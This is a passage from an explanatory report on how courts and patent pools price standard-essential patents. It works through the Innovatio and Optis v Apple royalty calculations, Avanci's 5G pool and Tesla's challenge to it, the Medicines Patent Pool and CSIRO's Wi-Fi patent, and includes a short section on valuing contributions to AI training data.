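He accepted an estimate that about 3,000 patents were essential to Wi-Fi. To allow for differences in their value, he used a 1998 study by the economist Mark Schankerman, which found that the top tenth of electronics patents accounted for 84% of the value of all of them. The top tenth of 3,000 is 300 patents, and Holderman treated all 19 of Innovatio's patents as belonging to that group:

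$$\$1.80 \times 0.84 \times \frac{19}{300} \approx \$0.096$$

The resulting royalty was about 9.6 cents per chip, whether the chip went into a cheap router or an expensive scanner. That was far closer to the manufacturers' proposal than to Innovatio's.

The assumption about the top tenth matters most. If the 19 patents had been of average value, the royalty would have been

$$\$1.80 \times \frac{19}{3{,}000} \approx \$0.011$$

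or about a cent. Placing them in the top tenth multiplied the price by 8.4, although Holderman described their importance to the standard only as moderate to moderate-high. Schankerman's study also did not examine Wi-Fi. It inferred the value of patents from how long their owners kept paying renewal fees in France, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. It is good evidence that a few patents are worth far more than the rest, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage among patents essential to a wireless standard decades later.

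The other inputs change the result less. With 2,000 essential patents instead of 3,000, the royalty would be about 14 cents. With a $5 chip and the same profit margin, it would be 3.2 cents. Choosing a chip price is difficult because prices fall over time, and a royalty based on an average over many years charges later products for the high prices of earlier ones.

Using the chip maker's profit as the total is also debatable. If every owner charged on this basis, the chip maker would have no profit left, which suggests that the total is too high. But competition may keep that profit small even when the technology is worth a great deal to users. Apple also relied on chip profit against Optis, arguing that the royalty should start from the phone's modem chip and that about $5 of profit per unit was an absolute limit. The English trial judge decided that focusing on the chip did not help to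 price the licence. American courts also try to exclude the value that an invention gains merely from being in the standard, and taking a share of chip profits does not exclude that value by itself.

### The High Court's price for Optis's patents

Optis asked for as much as $7.4 billion at the trial in 2022. The parties disagreed about which licences were comparable, but both wanted the court to choose the most similar ones and derive royalty rates from their lump sums. The judge, Marcus Smith, thought that deriving rates this way depended too much on subjective choices. He rejected the evidence of both sides' accountants and devised his own method.

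He took 19 licences with lump-sum payments. Eighteen were licences to Apple and the other was from Optis to Google, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Back to First Principles*. He divided each payment by the length of the licence in years, and then by the owner's share of the essential patents, to get the implied price of a year's licence to all the patents. In an example Birss invented to illustrate the method, an owner with 5% of the patents receives $2 million for a four-year licence. That is $500,000 a year, which implies a price of $10 million a year for all the patents.

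The real licences gave very different totals, and Smith averaged them. One with the chip maker Qualcomm pulled the average up sharply. Apple had badly needed Qualcomm's chips and had signed two days before a crucial deadline for a product launch. Smith replaced that licence's figure with an average taken from elsewhere in his table, a step that he admitted might "make a statistician blush". He settled on $2.7 billion a year and halved it, on the basis that half the money had paid for past sales. Optis held 0.38% of the patents after an adjustment for a recent licence between Apple and Ericsson:

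$$\$1{,}350\text{m} \times 0.0038 = \$5.13\text{m per year}$$

At that price, six past years and five future years came to $56.43 million. Birss estimated Apple's sales at roughly 220 million devices a year, which makes the royalty about 2 cents per device.

The method's most obvious flaw is that it ignores how many phones each payment covered. Suppose one company pays $10 million for 10 million phones and another pays $50 million for a billion phones. The second payment is five times as large, but it comes to 5 cents per phone, compared with $1 for the first. Google sells far fewer phones than Apple, so its licence looked cheap in Smith's table although its price per phone was high.

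Averaging was also a problem because it gave every licence equal weight. Birss concluded that licences implying such different totals could not all be good evidence of a fair price. He also objected to the halving, which Smith had chosen because it would best discourage hold-out. That aim does not help establish what companies had paid for in the past, which is a question of fact.

Neither side knew of this method until it saw a draft of the judgment, months after the trial. Lords Leggatt and Kitchin of the UK Supreme Court considered this a grave mistake and wrote that Smith "had set up the valuation task to fail", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026). Optis had also complained that when the parties pointed out arithmetic errors in the draft, Smith made other changes that kept the total close to his original figure. The Court of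 Appeal did not need to decide whether that was true.

### The Court of Appeal's 15 cents

The Court of Appeal went back to comparable licences and set a price itself instead of ordering a new trial. Birss relied on Optis's licence to Google and on Apple's licences from Ericsson, InterDigital, Nokia and Sisvel, and converted all five into a price in dollars per device for a 0.38% share of the patents. The public version of the judgment omits the resulting figures, but Google's price was well above the others.

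The Google licence was an attractive comparison because it covered Optis's own patents. Apple argued that Google had only paid about what it would have cost to fight Optis in court. If so, the price per phone would be a poor measure of the patents' value. For example, a company that pays $10 million to avoid $10 million in legal fees, and sells 10 million phones, appears to have paid a dollar per phone. At that rate, Apple would pay $220 million a year for 220 million devices. Smith had rejected Apple's explanation because Google would have examined such a payment carefully, and Birss agreed.

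Birss decided that the fair price lay between Google's price and the prices in the four Apple licences. He thought Apple's bargaining strength had pushed its prices down. He then used the top-down method to narrow the range. Smith had already rejected a total royalty of 15% of a phone's price as too high. For a $470 Google phone, 15% is $70.50, and 0.38% of that is 27 cents, so Optis's royalty had to be less than 27 cents.

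The evidence did not justify fine distinctions, in Birss's view, and he considered only 20, 15 and 10 cents. Ten cents was too far below Google's price. Twenty cents implied a total royalty of more than $50 on every phone, which he considered too much. Fifteen cents implied

$$\frac{\$0.15}{0.0038} \approx \$39.47$$

for all the patents. That was 8.4% of the price of the Google phone, 6.3% of a $625 iPhone from earlier in the period, and 3.9% of a newer $1,000 one. Apple's past and expected sales from 2013 to 2027, with a discount for the uncertain future ones, came to 3,347 million devices, and at 15 cents each the total was $502 million.

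Each five-cent difference therefore changed the award by about $167 million. On the same evidence, a judge who preferred 10 cents would have awarded $335 million, and one who preferred 20 cents, $669 million.

The Court of Appeal's lump sum was nearly nine times the High Court's, but its price per device was only about six and a half times as high. The rest of the difference came mostly from counting more years of past sales.

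### Why the Supreme Court rejected both

Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026) describes three mistakes by the Court of Appeal. Two of them were relying on the Google licence to decide what would be fair for Apple, and ruling that the patent owner is entitled to the highest royalty when several would be FRAND. If FRAND royalties ranged from 10 to 20 cents, awarding the highest instead of the lowest would have given Optis an extra $335 million.

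The remaining mistake concerned the time limit for lawsuits, usually six years. The Court of Appeal had held that judges should disregard this limit when setting a FRAND royalty for past sales. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, but Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the period of past sales that the lower court had used for Apple.

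According to Business Quarter, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the Court of Appeal could overturn the original price and calculate a new one, but objected to how it had done so. Linklaters noted that the judges repeatedly raised at the hearing how little of the trial evidence the Court of Appeal had reviewed. A judge who has heard the witnesses is better placed to decide how far Google's circumstances resembled Apple's.

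Apple also objected to the implied total of about $40 per phone. It told the UK Supreme Court that basic 4G phones sell for about $125 or less, so the same total would take nearly a third of their price. This is a good reason for caution in applying the figure to the whole industry. It is a weaker objection to what Apple should pay, since Apple's phones cost several times as much and cheaper phones could in principle carry a lower royalty.

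Optis was meanwhile suing Apple in Texas over American patents from the same portfolio. A jury there does not set a worldwide licence, but its award is another estimate of what some of the same inventions are worth.

| Decision | Award | Patents covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas jury, 2020 | $506.2 million | US patents in the lawsuit | Trial judge set the award aside |
| Texas jury, 2021 | $300 million | Five US patents | Appeals court threw it out in 2025 |
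| High Court, 2023 | $56.43 million | Worldwide portfolio | Court of Appeal replaced it |
| Court of Appeal, 2025 | $502 million | Worldwide portfolio | UK Supreme Court set it aside in 2026 |
| Texas jury, 2026 | Nothing | US patents in the lawsuit | Jury found no infringement |

The 2021 jury valued five American patents at more than five times the High Court's valuation of the whole portfolio. The Court of Appeal decided that, in this case, the American proceedings should set a "floor" for the worldwide royalty, according to the case summary in the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. The three Texas verdicts were far apart, so a floor set this way can change substantially.

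The two English prices differed mainly because the judges chose different methods and different licences, although they agreed on Optis's share of the patents and both relied on deals that Apple had signed. Better data alone would probably not have made the prices agree. The new trial should at least let both sides question the evidence for whichever method the next judge uses.

### Taking the decision away from the courts

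The UK Intellectual Property Office asked the American law professor Jorge Contreras to examine whether an official body could make prices more predictable. His report, *Rate-setting for Standard-Essential Patents* (2025), considers a board that would suggest a FRAND royalty for a particular patent owner and implementer. It also considers having an official body set a total royalty for all the patents essential to a standard, before or shortly after the standard is published. Contreras, who has been an expert witness for both patent owners and manufacturers, did the research in late 2023.

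Governments have long set prices in other fields. American agencies have set railway and electricity rates, the US Copyright Royalty Board sets some of the fees for using music, and Britain has a Copyright Tribunal. In many of these systems, the parties first try to agree, and a tribunal decides only if they fail. The tribunal can demand documents and hear every interested party, whereas a judge in a patent lawsuit normally hears only two.

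Contreras sees the power to compel participation as a major difference between public and private bodies. A government can require companies within its territory to take part. A private tribunal generally needs their consent, but courts in many countries will enforce its awards under the New York Convention, a treaty on arbitration. One academic proposal would create an international, non-governmental tribunal to set the total royalty for a standard and divide it among the patent owners. A bill in the United States would instead create an American court with exclusive power to set royalties for American essential patents, limiting foreign courts' ability to set them.

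Companies could also negotiate the total royalty as a group. Critics worry that manufacturers negotiating together would force royalties below a reasonable level. Contreras thinks group talks about a total royalty raise fewer concerns than talks between a group of manufacturers and a single patent owner, because the owners can form a group too.

The European Commission made the most developed official proposal in April 2023. The proposed regulation would have created a centre within the EU's intellectual property office to keep a register of essential patents and check a sample of them. Expert panels would have given non-binding opinions on the total royalty for a standard and on the terms of individual licences. An owner would generally have had to go through this procedure, which could take up to nine months, before suing over its patents in the EU. Some critics argued that the plan would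 violate the right to intellectual property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The regulation never became law. The European Parliament approved an amended version in February 2024, but the member states did not agree on a position. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. In November 2025 the Parliament voted to challenge the withdrawal in the CJEU.

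An official total royalty would have removed much of the uncertainty in *Optis v Apple*. If an authority had fixed $20 per phone for 4G, Optis's 0.38% share would have been worth 7.6 cents. The parties could still have argued over the share and the quality of the patents, but not over whether the total was $6 or $40. It is hard, though, to choose when to set the total. Before a standard is published, patent owners have less power to demand high prices, but nobody yet knows how valuable the standard will be. A few years later its value is clearer, but by then hold-up is possible.

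### Pricing a contribution to an AI model

A court deciding what an AI developer owed one contributor, such as a newspaper whose articles helped train a model, would need the same inputs as in a patent case. Whether the newspaper has any legal claim is a separate question.

A court would naturally start with comparable licences. Some publishers have sold AI companies access to their archives, often for confidential lump sums. To convert a lump sum into a royalty rate, an accountant would need to know what it covered. A phone royalty can be charged per phone, but a payment for articles could cover one model, every later model, or every answer the models give. The number of tokens a model will process over its lifetime is much harder to forecast than phone sales, and a developer may also use the model's output to train its successor. Two experts who agree about the contract could easily differ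 by a factor of ten on the price per million tokens.

A top-down calculation could use the amount of text. Suppose a developer had to divide $1 billion among everyone whose writing it used, and a newspaper had supplied 100 million of the 10 trillion tokens in the training data:

$$\$1\text{bn} \times \frac{100\text{m}}{10\text{tn}} = \$10{,}000$$

If the newspaper were in a top tenth that provided 84% of the value, as in *Innovatio*, it would receive $84,000. The formula works, but a court would lack nearly all the numbers needed to apply it.

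No court or agency has decided what total share of an AI company's revenue should go to contributors. Training data is only one input, along with chips, electricity, published research and the company's engineering work. A court that followed *Innovatio* and capped royalties at profit would award nothing against a developer that lost money, even if a billion people used its product.

The number of contributors to an AI model is also unknown. A technical standard is published, and patent owners have declared, however carelessly, which of their patents may cover it. AI developers often keep their training data secret, and much of it comes from people who did not sign what they wrote. A court could order disclosure, but it would then have to identify duplicates and decide who owned each text.

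The value of each contribution is the hardest input to find. A standard-essential patent is necessary in a fairly clear sense, but removing one newspaper from a training set might make no noticeable difference, because other sources report the same events. Suppose two newspapers contain the same information, and a model with access to either is worth $100 more than a model with neither. Removing only one newspaper wouldn't lower the model's value, so a court that measured each loss separately would award both nothing, even though removing both would lower the model's value by $100.

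One solution from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Whichever of the two newspapers joins first adds $100 and the other adds nothing, so each receives $50. An exact calculation for a real model would require training it on every possible combination of contributors. Twenty contributors can be combined in more than a million ways, and a large model may have millions of contributors. Researchers can approximate the answer, but different approximations give different results, and a court would have to choose among them, much as the English judges had to choose among ways of reading a licence.

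A claim on behalf of the public as a whole would avoid having to divide the royalty among contributors, since the claimant's share would be 100%. A court would still have to set the total royalty, and courts have so far put the total for mobile standards anywhere from 1% to 10% of a phone's price.

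## How patent pools collect and divide royalties

Avanci, a licensing company, charges car makers a single fee of $32 for each car with a 5G connection, which covers the life of the car. The licence covers the mobile patents of about 90 owners, who agree in advance how to divide the proceeds. Contracts in a patent pool of this kind set the total royalty and each owner's share, the two figures that the English courts struggled to find for Apple.

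Avanci owns no patents and calls itself a platform, but the US Justice Department assessed it as a pool. Delrahim (2020), then head of the department's antitrust division, reviewed Avanci's planned 5G licence and described its terms in detail.

### Joining, paying and auditing

To join, a patent owner submits a claim chart, which matches the wording of a patent to the parts of the standard that require the invention. Avanci sends the chart to an independent evaluator, who decides whether the patent is essential. The evaluator has no ties to the owner and earns the same fee whatever the decision. An owner needs only one essential patent to join.

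The evaluator does not check whether the patent is valid, and nobody evaluates most of the patents. Avanci's evaluators have examined thousands of claim charts, while the members had about 170,000 relevant patents in July 2024, according to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Tesla, Inc and another (Appellants) v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026). Many of those patents are national versions of the same invention, so the share of inventions evaluated is larger than the share of patents. Avanci considers it impractical to check every patent or even to publish a list. Its licence covers every essential patent that the members own, so a car maker buys protection from the members' patent claims without knowing exactly which patents it is paying for.

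The administrator then sets a price. Avanci consulted patent owners, car makers and parts suppliers separately, and offered the owners a fixed rate to accept or reject. It charges $29 per car instead of $32 if a car maker signs before selling its first 5G car, which saves $30 million over ten million cars. Early signatures are valuable because a company has little reason to take a licence unless it knows that its rivals will pay on comparable terms, which Barnett and O'Connor (2023) describe in *Transactional Solutions* as a collective action problem.

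The price usually stays the same when more patents enter the pool. Access Advance, which runs pools for video patents, began licensing its pool for the HEVC video standard in 2015 with about 500 patents, and the pool now has more than 30,000. The owners set the price assuming the pool would cover 34.5% of all essential HEVC patents. It now covers at least 80%, and existing licensees still pay the 2015 rates, so they pay less than half of what the owners had planned for each percentage point of coverage.

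Licensees report how many products they have sold and pay a fixed amount on each. Pool contracts commonly let an independent accountant inspect a licensee's books. If a car maker sold ten million 5G cars but reported only nine million, an audit would find that it owed another $32 million. Under-reporting on that scale would be hard to hide, since outsiders can generally verify how many cars each brand sells. Sales of cheap gadgets from hundreds of small factories are much harder to audit.

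Pool members can also license their patents separately, so someone has to prevent double payment. Qualcomm belongs to Avanci's pool but also offers car makers its own patents for $5 per 5G vehicle. Suppose Qualcomm's share of the pool's revenue were 10%, or $3.20 per car before Avanci's commission. A car maker that already had Qualcomm's licence could then get a credit of about $3.20 and pay Avanci $28.80. Avanci gives such credits when the patent owner instructs it to, although the patent owner and car maker can settle the overlap another way. Bloomberg Government's *Burgeoning Patent Licensing Programs Necessitate Best Practices* (2025), by patent lawyers David Kappos and Leslie Liu, recommends giving implementers a right to enforce the ban on double collection. In 2021 a German court criticised Access Advance's pool for lacking a fair way to refund duplicate royalties.

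### Dividing the money

The simplest formula divides royalties by patent count, so an owner with 10% of the patents in the pool receives 10% of the money. Several older pools worked roughly this way, counting only patents in the countries where companies made and sold the product.

Dividing royalties by patent count is easy and hard to dispute, but it rewards owners for holding many patents, even trivial ones. An owner can also raise its count by dividing one application into several patents. If an owner with 100 of a pool's 1,000 patents splits each of them in two, its share rises from 10% to 18% (200 of 1,100) without any new invention. Avanci counts patent families to limit this.

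Dividing by assessed value gives more to owners of important inventions. The difficulty is that someone has to assess the value, which brings back the disputes that a pool is meant to avoid. Avanci uses a compromise based on points:

$$R_i = C \times \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

*C* is the money left after Avanci's commission and taxes, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points that an owner has earned. In the terms that Delrahim reviewed, owners earned points in four ways:

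- An owner earned points for patent families that an evaluator had found essential, up to a maximum of 150.
- It earned points for the average yearly revenue from its other licences to mobile patents, over three years.
- It earned points for its technical contributions to the standards, as counted by an outside study.
- It could earn a limited number of points for enforcing its patents against car makers that refused a licence.

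The maximum makes a large difference to small owners. Suppose a pool distributes $100 million between owner A, with 900 essential families, and owner B, with 100. An expert judges that B's inventions are unusually important and account for 30% of the total value. If each family earns one point and no other points count, the results are:

| Method | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of families | $90 million | $10 million |
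| Number of families, up to 150 | $60 million | $40 million |
| Assessed value | $70 million | $30 million |

The maximum helps B here even if its patents are ordinary, so it serves more to attract small owners than to measure value. Points for licensing revenue instead favour companies with established licensing businesses. Hamer (2019), writing as Avanci's lawyer in *Letter of Request for Business Review of Avanci’s Proposed 5G Patent Platform*, defends revenue as a proxy for the market value of a portfolio. But past revenue also depends on how well a company bargains and how often it sues, so an owner that has excellent patents but has never had the money to enforce them would score badly.

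Anne Layne-Farrar and Josh Lerner, in research Delrahim cites, found that large contributors to a standard were less likely to join pools that divided royalties strictly by the number of patents each member contributed. The formula therefore affects how many patents the pool can offer as well as who gets the money.

### Why one price can be lower than many

Patents essential to the same standard are complements, meaning that an implementer needs a licence to all of them. When several owners of complements set their royalties separately, the total tends to be so high that it reduces even the owners' profits.

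A simple model shows why. Let *P* be the total royalty on a product and *Q* the quantity sold, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with demand

$$Q = 1 - P$$

Licensing costs nothing. If *n* owners price separately, each chooses its own royalty *p<sub>i</sub>* to maximise its profit, *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *P*), while taking the others' royalties as given. Its best choice is

$$p_i = 1 - P$$

Adding up the royalties of all *n* owners gives

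$$P = n(1-P) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

A pool instead chooses the total that maximises *P*(1 − *P*), which is 1/2 however many owners there are. With four owners, the results are:

| | Four separate owners | One pool |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Quantity sold | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total profit | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Profit per owner | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Benefit to buyers | 0.02 | 0.125 |

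The last row is the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay. Buyers and owners both gain from the pool because owners that set royalties separately ignore the harm they do to one another. An owner that raises its royalty keeps all the extra money on each product still sold, but every owner loses sales.

With 90 separate owners, the total price in this model would be about 0.99 and hardly anyone would buy. Real markets work far better than that. Owners negotiate with implementers, and owners who have made a FRAND promise cannot charge whatever they like. Barnett and O'Connor report an estimate that royalties on mobile patents come to less than half a percent of the mobile economy, and write that nobody has shown royalty stacking to be a systemic problem. The model explains well why owners of complements might want a pool, but it gives a poor estimate of how much a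 particular pool saves.

A pool has the opposite effect if its patents are substitutes. Suppose an implementer can use either of two patented methods. If the owners compete and licensing costs nothing, they undercut each other until the price is close to zero, but if they form a pool, they can charge 0.5. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this danger in *Efficient Patent Pools* (2004) and showed how letting members license their patents independently can guard against it.

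In a pool of two substitutes, each owner would earn half of the total profit of 0.25. Either owner could license its patent independently for 0.49 and take nearly the whole 0.25. The other would then lower its price, and competition would return. Independent licensing does not undermine a pool of complements in this way, because an implementer that licensed one patent at a discount would still need the others. Competition authorities can therefore insist on independent licensing without knowing exactly how the patents relate to one another.

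Delrahim relied partly on this safeguard when he decided not to challenge Avanci. He also relied on the requirement that patents be essential, because patents that a product must use together cannot be substitutes for each other. But owners who are free to license independently do not have to do so, and some may find the pool more profitable. Avanci's members also generally had to agree not to join a rival pool for the same products. Delrahim thought this could help car makers by keeping the patents in one place. Kappos and Liu are more critical of blanket bans on joining other pools, though they acknowledge that overlapping pools can confuse licensees and make them slower to accept a pool's licence.

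### Why the car maker pays

One company makes the chip for a car's mobile connection, another builds the chip into a module, and a third puts the module into a telematics unit, the box that connects the car to the network. The car maker then installs the unit. A patent owner could collect royalties from any of these companies, but generally not from more than one. Under the rule of patent exhaustion, an owner that has licensed a chip maker has no further claim under the same patent against companies that buy the chip.

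Avanci collects royalties from the car maker. Hamer argues that car makers are fewer and easier to identify than their suppliers, whose names are often confidential and may change from one model to the next. A car can also contain several telematics units, each with different parts. An administrator that collected on parts might charge twice for one car and miss another.

The choice also affects the price. Delrahim cites an estimate that connectivity brought car makers $670 in revenue per connected car in the United States in 2018. A $32 charge is about 5% of that revenue, but it would exceed the full price of a chip that cost $25. The chip maker could in theory add $32 to its price, but it might not know whether a particular chip would go into a car or an electricity meter, where a connection is worth much less.

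Parts suppliers objected to this arrangement. In the car industry, suppliers normally obtain any patent licences their parts need and compensate the car maker if somebody sues. Continental, a large German supplier, sued Avanci and several patent owners in the United States in 2019 because it wanted a licence of its own. A judge dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. In Germany, Nokia sued Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, and a Düsseldorf court asked the CJEU whether a patent owner must license suppliers that ask. The companies settled in 2021, before the CJEU answered. Two years later, Mercedes-Benz became the first named licensee of the 5G pool, as IPWatchdog's *Avanci’s new 5G Vehicle Program* (2023) reports.

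Avanci's licence protects suppliers while they make parts for a licensed car maker. They need separate licences from the patent owners to sell those parts to an unlicensed car maker or use them in other products. Delrahim thought the arrangement was unlikely to harm competition, but expressly did not decide whether an owner that refuses to license suppliers breaks its FRAND promise.

The company that pays the royalty may pass the cost on to others. A car maker can raise its prices or press its suppliers for cheaper parts, and a chip maker that paid the royalty could try to charge the car maker more. The choice of which company pays mostly determines how easily the administrator can find the payer and calculate what it owes.

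### Tesla's challenge to the price

Tesla wanted to sell 5G cars in Britain and thought the $32 price was too high. In December 2023 it sued Avanci and InterDigital, an American company that licenses its patents through the pool, in the High Court in London. It asked the court to declare that the price was not FRAND and to set a lower one.

Avanci replied that it had never made a FRAND promise. The patent owners make that promise to ETSI, and Avanci is only their agent. Each owner's promise covers only its own patents. If a court accepted both points, a car maker could challenge any one owner's price but not the pool's. CCIA, a trade association whose members include companies that need such licences, warned in its *Intervener's written case* that owners' FRAND duties would in effect lapse once they pooled their patents.

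The High Court struck out Tesla's licensing claims in July 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision by a majority in March 2025. According to Comparative Patent Remedies (2025), Lord Justice Arnold, who dissented, compared Avanci to collective management organisations, which license many owners' rights together. On 27 July 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed Tesla's appeal.

The judges ruled that English courts can hear the case. Only about 7% of the patents in the pool are British, according to Freshfields' *A big splash in a patent pool!* (2026). But the judges held that the claim was about the terms for using InterDigital's British patents, even though the resulting licence would be worldwide. They also rejected a court in Delaware as an alternative, because it would probably refuse to set a price for foreign patents. Tesla could sue Avanci along with InterDigital,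 although Avanci had made no promise to Tesla.

On the substance, the judges decided only that Tesla had a real prospect of success, a low hurdle. They saw nothing in the wording of the FRAND promise to suggest that it ends when owners license through an agent. They also said that negotiating with every owner separately might be impracticable, and considered this a powerful argument for Tesla. The trial court must still decide whether the promise applies to a joint offer, whether a licence to the whole pool is the only FRAND licence for InterDigital's British patents, and whether $32 is too high. Avanci maintains that Tesla's claims have no merit, and notes that more than 100 car brands have signed on the same published terms.

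ip fray's *Tesla wins UK Supreme Court appeal against InterDigital, Avanci* disputes that separate deals are impracticable, pointing out that Tesla has signed one with Huawei. One deal is weak evidence that a car maker could sign 89, the number of owners in the pool by the time of the hearing. At an assumed cost of $1 million per negotiation, 89 deals would cost $89 million before any royalties. A company selling a million 5G cars would pay Avanci $32 million.

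Before this ruling, a car maker that disliked a pool's price could pay it or wait for an owner to sue. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Tesla v InterDigital & Avanci* (2026) calls the new option of going to court first the judgment's most important practical effect. This option could reduce hold-up if the price is excessive, but it could also give a reluctant car maker another reason to delay payment.

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, opposed Tesla's appeal. It argued that many patent owners see little difference between the returns from a pool and from licensing on their own, so a risk that judges will cut the price could persuade them to leave. Avanci had warned the Court of Appeal that the 5G pool might collapse. Access Advance has predicted a "death spiral" in which owners' departures make the licence less useful, driving away licensees and then more owners.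 It suggests that a court should at most rule that a price is not FRAND and let the owners set a new one.

Some owners would probably be more likely to leave a pool than others. Suppose a court cut the price from $32 to $20 per car. Ignoring commission, an owner with a 5% share would get $1 per car instead of $1.60, and would leave only if it could earn more than $1 by itself after paying for negotiations and lawsuits. Qualcomm, which has signed more than 50 of its own 5G agreements with the car industry, could do that far more easily than a university with a few patents. Access Advance has an interest in keeping judges from changing its prices, but a pool could lose a lot of its value even if only its largest members left.

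### Owners who stay out

An owner may also do better by never joining. In the four-owner model, suppose that three owners form a pool and the fourth stays out. There are now two sellers, so the total price is 2/3 and each seller charges 1/3:

$$\text{profit of each seller} = \frac{1}{3} \times \left(1 - \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.111$$

The outsider earns 0.111 instead of the 0.0625 it would have earned in the pool. The three members split another 0.111, so each gets 0.037, which is less than the 0.04 it would have earned without a pool. Each owner would therefore prefer that the others join while it stays out.

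An unequal division can help persuade owners to join. If the pool offered the fourth owner 0.12, the other three could share the remaining 0.13 and still earn about 0.043 each. The pool could not make the same offer to all four, because that would take 0.48 and the whole pool earns only 0.25. Avanci has done unusually well at attracting members, and estimates that they hold about 90% of the world's essential 4G and 5G patents.

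Owners of patents on HEVC, which compresses video to save storage and internet capacity, were less united. The licensing company MPEG LA launched a pool in 2014, a rival group of owners announced HEVC Advance (now run by Access Advance) in 2015, and a third group launched Velos Media in 2017. Some owners joined none of them. A manufacturer that wanted full coverage needed several licences and could not easily tell what they would cost in total. In the model, three pools of complementary patents charge a total of 3/4, while a single pool would charge 1/2.

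Large technology companies, including Google, Amazon and Netflix, had meanwhile formed an alliance in 2015 to develop a royalty-free alternative, partly because HEVC royalties were uncertain. The pools later began to consolidate. MPEG LA's programme passed to Via, which sold its HEVC business, along with patents on a newer video standard, to Access Advance for $25 million, as Sisvel's *UK Supreme Court hands Tesla major win* (2026) reports. But consolidation after a decade does not recover the sales and goodwill that the patent owners lost in the meantime, and no administrator can compel the remaining outsiders to join. The same would be true of a pool for AI foundation models.

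### Who sues when nobody pays

Avanci cannot sue a car maker for infringement, because it owns no patents and its members have not authorised it to sue on their behalf. If a car maker ignores Avanci's letters, any member can still sue it over that member's own patents.

Each pool member would rather leave it to another member to sue a company that has not taken a licence. Suppose a lawsuit costs $5 million and, if it succeeds, leads a car maker to pay the pool $40 million. The members as a group would gain $35 million, but an owner with a 5% share that paid for the lawsuit would receive only $2 million, a net loss of $3 million. Under Avanci's rules, the owner can ask for its legal costs back if the lawsuit leads to a pool licence. If it recovered them in full, it would gain $2 million.

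Reimbursement after a win may still be too little. If the chance of success were 50%, the owner's expected result would be

$$0.5 \times \$2\text{m} - 0.5 \times \$5\text{m} = -\$1.5\text{m}$$

This is one reason to give owners extra points for enforcement. Delrahim recognised that such rewards might encourage members with weak patents to sue car makers that had not infringed any patents. He thought this unlikely because the pool covers so many patents that a maker of connected cars is probably infringing some of them. The rewards are also limited.

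A successful patent lawsuit can have immediate effects. After InterDigital won an injunction against Disney over video technology in Europe's Unified Patent Court, Disney switched off high-quality video on its streaming services in several important European markets. A pool whose members couldn't obtain such orders would depend on the companies it billed to pay voluntarily.

### A pool for cheaper medicines

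The Medicines Patent Pool uses similar contracts to make drugs cheaper. Unitaid, an international health agency, founded it in Geneva in 2010. The pool negotiates licences with companies that own patents on medicines, then sublicenses generic drug makers to produce and sell those medicines in specified, mostly poorer countries. Several generic drug makers can compete to supply the same medicine, which lowers its price.

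Combining patents is particularly useful for treating HIV, because a daily pill often contains several drugs developed by different companies. In 2014 ViiV Healthcare licensed its drug dolutegravir through the pool. Generic manufacturers combined it with two other drugs in a single pill, and by 2023 a year's treatment cost less than $45 through the Global Fund, a large buyer of medicines for poorer countries.

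Royalties are low and often zero. Pfizer's 2021 licence for its Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid covered 95 countries with about 53% of the world's population. Pfizer waived all royalties while the World Health Organization classed Covid-19 as an international emergency. After that, the licence set royalties in middle-income countries at 5% on sales to public buyers and 10% on sales to private buyers, with no royalties in the poorest countries. Donors pay most of the pool's running costs, so it does not need a commission on sales.

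Drug companies can afford to take part because they would have earned little in many of these countries anyway. They keep the rich markets where they make most of their money, and they may improve their reputations or avoid pressure for compulsory licences, in which governments let others use a patent without the owner's consent. But each company decides which drugs and countries to include. The Paxlovid licence left out Brazil, despite its large number of Covid-19 deaths, and the pool could not make Pfizer add it.

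## Government and university inventors in court

A public inventor is a government laboratory, public agency or university that owns patents on its own research. The Medicines Patent Pool depends on drug companies to volunteer their patents, but a public inventor can sue companies that use its work without paying. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sued companies over a Wi-Fi patent and had received more than A$450 million by 2015, according to the National Museum of Australia.

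### A patent from radio astronomy

Indoors, radio signals bounce off walls and furniture, so copies of a signal reach the receiver at slightly different times and interfere with one another. Engineers call this the multipath problem. It gets worse at high data speeds, because the echo of one piece of data overlaps with the next. John O'Sullivan, an Australian engineer, had dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s while looking for faint radio signals from black holes.

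In 1990 O'Sullivan and four CSIRO colleagues set out to build a wireless network that ran at 100 megabits per second, when existing ones ran at one or two. Their solution splits the data across many radio frequencies. Each frequency carries its part slowly enough that echoes of the signal do little harm, and the receiver puts the parts back together. The Register's *CSIRO patent-trolls ALL OF AMERICA!* (2012), which defends CSIRO, describes the invention as a combination of known radio techniques. CSIRO obtained its US patent in January 1996 and, according to CSIRO's *Wireless LANs*, corresponding patents in 18 other countries.

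CSIRO could not find an established company to develop the technology. In 1997 two professors at Macquarie University in Sydney and one of the CSIRO inventors founded Radiata to make the chips. Radiata took a licence from CSIRO in February 1998. The equipment maker Cisco bought Radiata in 2001 for about $300 million and took over the licence.

### A promise for one version of Wi-Fi

In October 1998 the IEEE asked CSIRO for a letter of assurance for a new version of Wi-Fi called 802.11a. CSIRO replied in December that if the new version required its patent, it would license anyone who asked in writing, on reasonable terms and at its then-current royalty rates. In 1999 the IEEE adopted 802.11a, which did require the patent.

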